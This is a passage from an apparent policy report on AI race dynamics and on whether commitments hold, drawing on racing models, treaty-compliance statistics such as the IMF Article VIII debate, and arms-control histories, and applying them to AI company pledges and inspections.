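*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to another team that succeeds.

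When no team knows anyone's capability, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the probability to zero.

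If the same two teams fully know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a close rival takes more risk. This is compatible with the advice to detect breaches quickly, because in this model the race happens only once and nobody has promised anything, so no team can use what it learns to punish another. Information about who is ahead may well be harmful even where information about who is cheating helps.

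Recent work focuses more on the number of companies and what they can observe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

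The simple model is closest to the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, the companies may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one numerical example, a company slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless also races, because it values racing at 0.3448 and slowing down at 0.3396.

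Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their progress until they deploy a model. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough, as in the simple model, because a company that cheats uses the delay to build a lasting lead. When the risk is high enough, restraint can last whatever the delay. But racing is also stable, however short the delay, so better monitoring cannot guarantee restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to states. In its simple model, an agreement is more stable the less a defector's head start improves its chance of winning.

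Faster detection can even backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that cannot restart once they stop, and each company suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no company would gain by abandoning alone) ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the companies may both stop immediately or both continue. In this case, somewhat faster detection means a company loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, which can eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately. Speeding up detection further restores that outcome.

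All these models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a simplified race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players did not behave measurably more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, which suggests that people's restraint depends on their rival's. That finding came from analyses that were not planned in advance. The players had also made no promises and could not cause a disaster that harmed both sides.

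### Outside the model

The model relies on each company's threat to drop its safeguard if the other does, but that threat may not be credible. After a breach is discovered, both companies would earn more by returning to the safeguard (3 each) than by continuing without it (1 each). A company that expects its rival to see this has little reason to fear punishment for cheating. Carrying out the threat would also endanger people, and R, T and P don't include that harm.

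An outside penalty avoids both problems. With T = 5 and a delay of seven periods, a fine of about 1.8 on discovery, on top of the collapse in trust, would deter a breach. That is less than one period's honest earnings. With T = 7 and the same delay, the fine would have to be about 23.6. In both cases, the fine would have to be larger if it replaced the collapse in trust.

Punishment is also harder to organise among many companies than between two. Downs and colleagues suggest that states might limit a demanding treaty to members that will rarely need to break it. This would work less well for AI companies, because a rival left out of the agreement can still win the race.

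The model also doesn't include the option of rewriting a promise. A company that openly withdraws gives up the gain from breaking its promise secretly. If rivals responded at once, it would get P instead of R, so withdrawing would never be worthwhile. A company that rewrites its promise anyway may believe that its rivals will react slowly or not at all, or that they were never keeping to the safeguard.

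## Statistical studies of whether states keep treaties

Models can identify the conditions under which a promise could hold, but researchers need records of behaviour to learn whether real promises are kept. Treaties provide far more of these records than AI pledges do. About 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in effect when *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) reviewed the research. The main obstacle to using these records is the selection effect.

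Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 states, signing a treaty has no effect on how often states break a certain rule. Fifty of the states favour open markets and break the rule 20 percent of the time, while the other 50 break it 80 percent of the time. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second sign, signers break the rule 32 percent of the time and non-signers 68 percent, so the treaty would appear to have cut violations by more than half even though it had no effect.

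Researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random, as in a drug trial, so they look for non-signers that otherwise resemble the signers. They disagree about how to find these matches.

### The dispute over Article VIII

The best-documented disagreement concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. A government that accepts Article VIII promises to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other routine transactions abroad. New members may keep their restrictions under transitional terms that have no deadline, and many did so for decades. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. The IMF does not directly reward acceptance and very rarely punishes a breach. It publishes data on which countries have restrictions, so researchers have a yes-or-no measure of behaviour for each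 year.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used these data for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signers had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signers in 76 percent, according to the counts in von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). To see how much of this gap economic circumstances explained, Simmons used a logit regression, which estimates how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors included swings in trade prices, the balance of payments, growth, currency reserves, IMF loans and the time since the last restriction. With these factors held equal, a non-signer had an 87 percent chance of imposing restrictions and a signer 69 percent.

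The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had last had restrictions and was close to zero after six years. Simmons attributes it to reputation, arguing that investors and traders prefer predictable governments, so a signer that has lapsed wants to regain their trust quickly. Governments also broke the promise more often when others in their region did, and less often if they had a strong rule of law, which fits this explanation. Democracy made no clear difference.

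Signers with more competent bureaucracies were more likely to break the rule, apparently because controlling who gets foreign currency takes administrative skill. This result fits poorly with the managerial view, since it suggests that capacity can make it easier to break a promise to refrain from something.

The regression could not control for how determined a government was to open its economy, because nobody had measured this. A determined government would be more likely both to sign the treaty and to avoid restrictions, and the resulting difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the treaty.

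Von Stein reanalysed the data with this problem in mind. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. By the time they signed, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF usually pressed members to remove their restrictions before signing, which helps explain this pattern.

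To allow for unmeasured causes, von Stein estimated one equation for signing and separate equations for restrictions among signers and non-signers. In outline:

tendency to sign = measured causes + u

tendency to restrict = measured causes + e

Here u and e stand for all the factors missing from the data. If countries that are unexpectedly keen to sign are also unexpectedly reluctant to impose restrictions, u and e are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression exaggerates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 among signers and −0.34 among non-signers, though the second could be due to chance. Once the model accounted for these correlations, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

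Von Stein concludes that Article VIII works mainly by screening out governments that do not intend to stay open, because qualifying for it takes enough political effort to deter them. Investors can therefore learn something about a country from its signature, even though signing does little to change the country's conduct. Governments imposed restrictions more often in the years after signing than in the signing year itself, which is hard to square with the alternative explanation that they behaved well in advance to protect the reputation they were about to stake.

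Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty. They also found a technical fault in Von Stein's signing equation, which included a variable marking the years after signature. Because that variable perfectly predicts that a country has signed, an equation of this type has no valid solution.

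Simmons and Hopkins then put the fault aside and changed the models one feature at a time, to see where the two estimates parted. These are their results for a country one year after its last restriction:

| Model | Estimated reduction in the probability of restrictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit model | 26 points | 20 to 32 |
| Same model in probit form, a close relative of logit | 22 points | 17 to 27 |
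| Original model with von Stein's simpler allowance for time | 12 points | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model with the selection correction switched off | 16 points | 3 to 31 |
| Von Stein's full model | 13 points | −4 to 29 |

The selection correction removes only three or four points from the estimated effect. Most of the disagreement comes from how each model adjusts for the time since a country's last restriction, and Simmons and Hopkins accept both methods as reasonable. This undermines both von Stein's claim that selection explains the gap and the original peak estimate of 27 points. With the simpler adjustment for time, the effect falls to about 2 points in the second year even without the selection correction.

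For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each signer with a similar non-signer. They took six-year windows for 66 countries that signed in the fifth year, and looked for close matches among 1,634 windows without a signature. The members of each pair had restrictions equally often in the first four years and were economically similar. Simmons and Hopkins also matched on openness to foreign capital and membership of GATT or the WTO, as signs of political will. Signers were 17.7 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions in the signing year (95 percent interval −0.7 to 35.6) and 24.2 points less likely in the following year (3.9 to 43.1).

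The intervals are wide, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Matching also left out about a third of the signers because they had no close match. The remaining signers were unusual in that 66 percent of them, in one set of matches, still had restrictions the year before they signed. Since the IMF seldom let a country sign with restrictions in place, part of the sudden drop may reflect the entry requirement rather than reluctance to break a promise.

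Later researchers on Article VIII found that a government's shift to the left or right also affects compliance, which none of these models included. Simmons concedes that the available remedies for selection are "highly imperfect". Signing probably made some difference in the first year or two after a country opened up. But its effect was much smaller than the raw gap of 50 points, so judging Article VIII by its signers' record alone would greatly overstate its effect.

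### Pooled evidence from many treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much broader study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records for statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, they found 224, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The combined studies covered 53 treaties.

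Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only treaties on trade and finance showed measurable progress towards their goals. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security did not. Two of the largest benefits for social and civil liberties came from GATT, whose members saw less child labour and easier migration. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and expect no consequences if they ignore them.

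The researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and vaccination rates. A large study can therefore score higher than a small one even if it found a smaller effect. The pooled figure also keeps any bias in the original studies, including selection effects. A field may show no measurable effect because it has too few good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. Results for a single treaty can also depend on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* reports that Simmons, in separate work on the same convention, found a weak improvement in measles vaccination and none in vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

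The finding on enforcement bears on the dispute between the managerial and enforcement views. Outside trade and finance, penalties such as fines or expulsion were the only design choice linked to better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency, which are closer to what Chayes and Chayes recommend, showed no such link. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

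That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. CTV News reports that enforcement provisions appeared in two of the five environmental treaties and in none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties. The study's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned the comparison in advance, so they did not choose it for its results. But those two treaties may differ from the rest in many ways besides their penalties, and negotiators who include penalties may be more serious from the outset.

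Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, but according to Nautilus, treaties in this field worked with or without them. Supporters of the enforcement view could argue that trading partners and investors punish breaches even when a treaty has no enforcement provisions, much as Simmons argued about Article VIII, while supporters of the managerial view could argue that trade treaties suit their members' interests. The pooled data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

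Treaties also appeared to have larger effects in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing socialise governments into better behaviour. Von Stein's work suggests another explanation, that governments tend to sign when they are already changing their behaviour.

### Motive and capacity in the European Union

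None of these studies directly tests why states break their promises. The European Union (EU) is a better case for studying this because it both offers its members help and takes them to court. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) describes the EU's methods as a ladder that starts with help and ends with sanctions.

The EU starts by trying to prevent breaches. It helps pay for environmental protection and for poorer regions to adjust to the common market. New members may get extra time to comply, as Spain and Portugal did with the internal market rules. From 1993 to 1999, the Karolus programme paid for officials who apply EU rules to spend time in other countries' administrations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also publishes guidance where unclear rules have caused needless breaches.

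If a state still breaks the law, the Commission can open a case against it and take that case to the European Court of Justice. The two sides negotiate informally throughout, and financial sanctions are the last step. Private citizens and companies can also enforce their EU rights in national courts, so the system does not depend on the Commission noticing every breach. Member states can sue one another too, but they hardly ever do, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble and prefer to leave enforcement to a neutral body.

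Tallberg found support for both explanations of non-compliance. States broke EU rules because adjusting was costly and because their legislatures and administrations could not keep up. Combining help with coercion made the EU "exceedingly effective in combating detected violations", so most breaches were temporary. Tallberg also compared the EU with treaty systems for trade, the environment and human rights. Where members had added stronger enforcement, existing help also worked better.

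This is evidence against treating help and threats as rival approaches, but it does not show how much each contributes, because the EU applies them together and no similar group of states received only one. Official figures on suspected breaches also depend on who complains and where the Commission looks, so a state with alert citizens and active courts may appear to break the law more often than one where nobody checks.

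In 2010, the political scientist Tanja Börzel and colleagues compared EU member states statistically and found that powerful states broke EU law most often, while small states with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. The first result fits the enforcement view, since powerful states can better withstand pressure, and the second fits the managerial view. Efficient administration was associated with compliance in this study but with violations of Article VIII, probably because much EU law requires governments to act, for example by passing and applying new rules, whereas Article VIII requires them not to restrict payments.

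### Applying these results to AI companies

The statistical methods would be hard to use on AI pledges. Simmons and Hopkins had 1,634 time windows to choose from and still found no close match among non-signers for about a third of their signers. The White House and Seoul pledges had about 16 signers each, including most of the leading developers, so no unsigned company closely resembles OpenAI or Google.

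Even 16 perfectly matched pairs would provide little evidence. The estimated 24-point effect of Article VIII was based on roughly 45 pairs and had an uncertainty interval about 39 points wide. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, 16 pairs would give an interval about 66 points wide, and a 24-point effect would be indistinguishable from zero. Researchers would also need a measure of conduct as clear as the IMF's annual record of restrictions.

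With so few companies, it is more useful to compare signers with their own earlier conduct, as Von Stein does for treaties, than to match them with similar non-signers. Anthropic, for example, published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot explain why it has one. A comparison with non-signers could also miss part of a pledge's effect if those companies copy the signers' practices, a problem Simmons notes in research on treaties.

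The reputational argument may be weaker for voluntary AI pledges, which are not law. Simmons describes survey experiments in which the political scientist Michael Tomz told some people that a policy violated international law, and they were much more likely to oppose it. Tomz chose who received this information, so selection does not explain the difference, although opinions in a survey do not necessarily become pressure on a government. A company can also rewrite its own pledge, while a government can never withdraw its acceptance of Article VIII.

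The EU results depend on a commission that investigates violations, courts that rule on them and citizens who can sue. Voluntary AI pledges have none of these. Tallberg's evidence supports building such institutions, but it gives little reason to expect guidance and technical help to work as well without them.

An AI pledge is also a weaker screen than Article VIII, because signing one is weaker evidence of the signer's intentions. The IMF generally expected a government to remove its restrictions before it accepted Article VIII. The companies that signed at Seoul had until the next summit to produce a safety framework, so they received credit for the promise before they had done the difficult part.

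## Case histories from arms control

When there are too few commitments to analyze statistically, a single well-documented case can still be informative. Some arms control cases are well documented because archives, defectors and inspectors have revealed what governments were able to do, what they hoped to gain by cheating, and how others found out.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. They looked at each arrangement's purpose and powers, who ran it, and what happened when a member seemed to break the rules. They concluded that strong inspection powers are essential. Inspection would have helped in some cases, but in others governments already knew about the breach and could not stop it.

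### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. A British draft had provided for verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision, so the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

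The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, announcing that it had no such weapons. Around the time it signed, its leaders decided to rebuild their existing weapons programme around genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that Wasil and colleagues say employed more than 50,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

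Proof of the violation came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the two Western governments, but the visits had stopped by 1994 without reaching the military laboratories. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin senior officials went back to calling the old programme purely defensive. It remains uncertain how much of the programme Russia dismantled, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

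Lack of means cannot explain why the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, since ending its weapons programme would have saved money. Ambiguity in the convention doesn't explain it either. The convention allows defensive research, which provided a cover story, but no honest reading of it allows machines for filling bombs with germs. The motive is less clear because the documents behind the decision are still secret. Zilinskas thinks some of the pressure came from Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West and used a military argument to get funding for genetic engineering. Security officers also told scientists that the Americans were cheating, though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

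The secrecy weakens the managerial argument that officials make complying with a treaty routine and then defend it. One virus institute had about 4,200 staff, of whom some 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Those who might have objected often had no official knowledge of the offensive work.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the same years the Soviet Union also broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, even though the United States could check compliance from space. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. A large radar that warns of an attack can also help guide defensive missiles, so the treaty allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Both sides used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

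In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet land. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted. The United States rejected this explanation and by 1985 was formally calling the radar a violation. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site and then stopped building. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions and told the Soviet parliament that it had violated the treaty.

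Soviet planners had known this from the start. They chose the site because a lawful one further north, on frozen ground, would have been more expensive. The breach therefore fits the enforcement view, but the way it ended is consistent with both theories. The United States removed the Soviet excuses one at a time, as Chayes and Chayes recommend, and withheld a treaty that Moscow wanted. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most.

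In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His government was still denying that it had biological weapons, though Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the germ programme, defected that same month. A change of leader can't explain why the government confessed to one breach and hid the other. A better explanation is that satellites could see the radar, while the germ programme was easier to hide. The armed forces may also have valued the germ programme more than a half-built radar.

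### Chemical weapons destroyed late, and chemical weapons used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons and gave members ten years to destroy their stocks, extendable to 2012. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), monitors the destruction. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven.

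Russia was short of money after the Soviet collapse. Its parliament voted no funds for destroying its chemical weapons until 2001, and foreign governments later paid part of the bill. The United States had the money, but residents near the storage sites opposed incinerators, permits took years, and Congress required other methods to be tried in Colorado and Kentucky. Both governments reported the delays. In 2011 the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with only Iran voting against, let them continue past the deadline with stricter reporting requirements. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

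This is close to what the managerial view predicts: open delay, help from others, no punishment, and eventual compliance. However, will and capacity were not wholly separate, since some Russian officials responsible for the destruction had opposed it. Destroying a declared stock also doesn't guarantee later restraint. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

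Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them out within a year. But its forces kept using chemical weapons, and OPCW investigators attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force. Members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021. Russia used its position on the Security Council to protect Syria from harsher penalties.

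A state needs no money or expertise to refrain from dropping chlorine on a town, so Syria's motives explain its breach. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back although it was hardly richer, which also suggests that Assad's government had not lacked the means to comply.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes from arms control cases that international inspectors provide valuable information but depend on powerful states for enforcement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at twelve hours' notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it, but no state has ever asked for one. Voluntary arrangements constrain powerful members even less. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on arms exports,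 works by consensus and has no procedure for expulsion, so Russia could stay in after invading Ukraine and block updates to the control lists.

### The end of two nuclear treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed about 2,700 of them by 1991. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned.

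In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. American officials later said they thought Russia had used this rule to disguise its tests, firing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile had a forbidden range and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

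If the American account is right, Russia used a gap in the rules as cover, much as the Soviet Union had at Krasnoyarsk. It also had a new motive, because China and other neighbours outside the treaty had built missiles of this kind since 1987. More years of monitoring at the Votkinsk gate would probably not have exposed the missile, because a different manufacturer made it. Once the United States had detected it, the main penalty available was to leave the treaty, which freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

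New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two governments exchanged data and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. In March 2020 the pandemic left both unable to carry out inspections, so they paused them. By August 2022 travel was possible again and inspections could have resumed, but Russia refused. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

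Russia broke the procedural obligations but said it would still respect the substantive ones, the limits on warheads and launchers. Without inspections, this claim became harder to judge. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an American compliance report's assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Russian foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

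On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said he saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). Negotiations had still not begun in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The remaining restraint is an unverified Russian promise that lapses if the other side exceeds the limits. It closely resembles an AI company's competitor clause.

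The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran broke down despite verification. International inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the terms at first, then gradually abandoned them. Wasil and colleagues take this as a sign that agreements depend heavily on key states' willingness to follow through.

### Inspection that reassures but also harms

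These histories concern treaties that governments signed, but such treaties are rare. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually gain by agreeing to limits, and a state could dispel fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors look anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

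In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches it. In simplified notation, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

d[a + m(1 − a)]S ≥ d·a·G − k.

Here, *a* is the chance that a secret effort produces weapons within one period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is how much better off a newly armed cheat is than one who gets caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *d* is the discount factor. The left-hand side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

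With the invented values d = 0.9, a = 0.2, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.2, the promise holds if m is at least 36 percent. If spies and satellites can achieve that, the agreement needs no inspectors. If they cannot, the first state has to admit inspectors, and the more it reveals, the more the other side gains by attacking or rearming instead of keeping the agreement. If the other side does better by attacking or rearming once m passes 50 percent, any level between 36 and 50 percent supports an agreement. But if G rises to 8, the minimum rises to 61 percent, and no level of inspection is both reassuring enough and safe enough. Without the danger of exposure, an agreement is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties can inspect more.

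Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in plain sight, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory for civilian planes could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed the weakness of its defences, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

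Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Observers who infer guilt from obstruction can therefore be badly wrong, even about a government that has cheated before.

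The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections on their own soil. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one factory on each side, and the Americans developed a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors and better satellites can also help, as long as both sides trust the inspectors to keep secrets.

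The same episode also supports an objection to the theory. The Soviet leadership became willing to accept inspections partly because it decided that its generals were hiding incompetence more than strength. If leaders reassess the danger of inspection once they want an agreement, the trade-off depends partly on politics. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a later book, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The theory is also better at explaining why states fail to sign treaties than why they break them. Russia had accepted New START's inspections for nine years before it refused to resume them.

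The amount of inspection a treaty needs is also partly a political question. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections.

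### Patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors looked for broader patterns in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They began the analysis at a two-day research event in April 2026 and report three main findings.

The number of parties to a treaty is closely related to who inspects. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties among many states use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

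Second, all ten clauses that protect spy satellites and similar national systems from interference appear in two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Third, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

One proposal for AI is a purpose-built international inspectorate that would monitor continuously and visit sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. The Syrian case supports using automatic triggers, since a right to inspect does little good if nobody dares to use it. But an automatic trigger helps only with detection, and a great power could still protect the violator from punishment.

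The database records how governments designed their treaties, but it cannot show that a design caused compliance, and it omits agreements that governments never reached. If states accept inspectors mainly where inspection is fairly safe, copying a successful treaty's design may not work for a more sensitive technology.

### From missiles to chips, software and companies

Case histories omit breaches that nobody discovered. Someone listing violations in 1978 would have had no firm evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was then several years old. The known cases therefore can't show how often states cheat or how often inspection deters them. But they show that states sometimes fall short of their commitments even when the rules are clear and they have ample means to comply, and that some serious delays go unpunished.

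The most relevant arms control cases depend on which part of AI a promise covers. Daley compares the data centres that train frontier models with both missile silos and biological laboratories. Thousands of advanced chips need power, cooling and buildings, which outsiders can find. But the same chips may serve medical research, commercial products and military planning, much as a fermenter can make beer or a biological weapon. A limit on large data centres is therefore closer to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, while a limit on their use is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. Promises to destroy a dangerous model would be harder to check than promises to destroy missiles, because inspectors who watch a file being deleted cannot rule out another copy.

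Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify further differences. An inspector at the OPCW or the nuclear inspectorate earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

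Better monitoring technology may not remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Daley warns that AI tools for detecting a forbidden training run could also reveal a rival's research schedule from harmless-looking records. A state that fears this will disclose less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can verify exactly what it reveals, but concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

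Inspections are less dangerous for companies than for states. A developer that admits an auditor risks its trade secrets but not an invasion, and it can sue an auditor who leaks those secrets, whereas rival states have no court to turn to. An AI company therefore has less excuse than Iraq had for refusing outside inspectors, though a refusal still doesn't prove that the company is hiding a breach.

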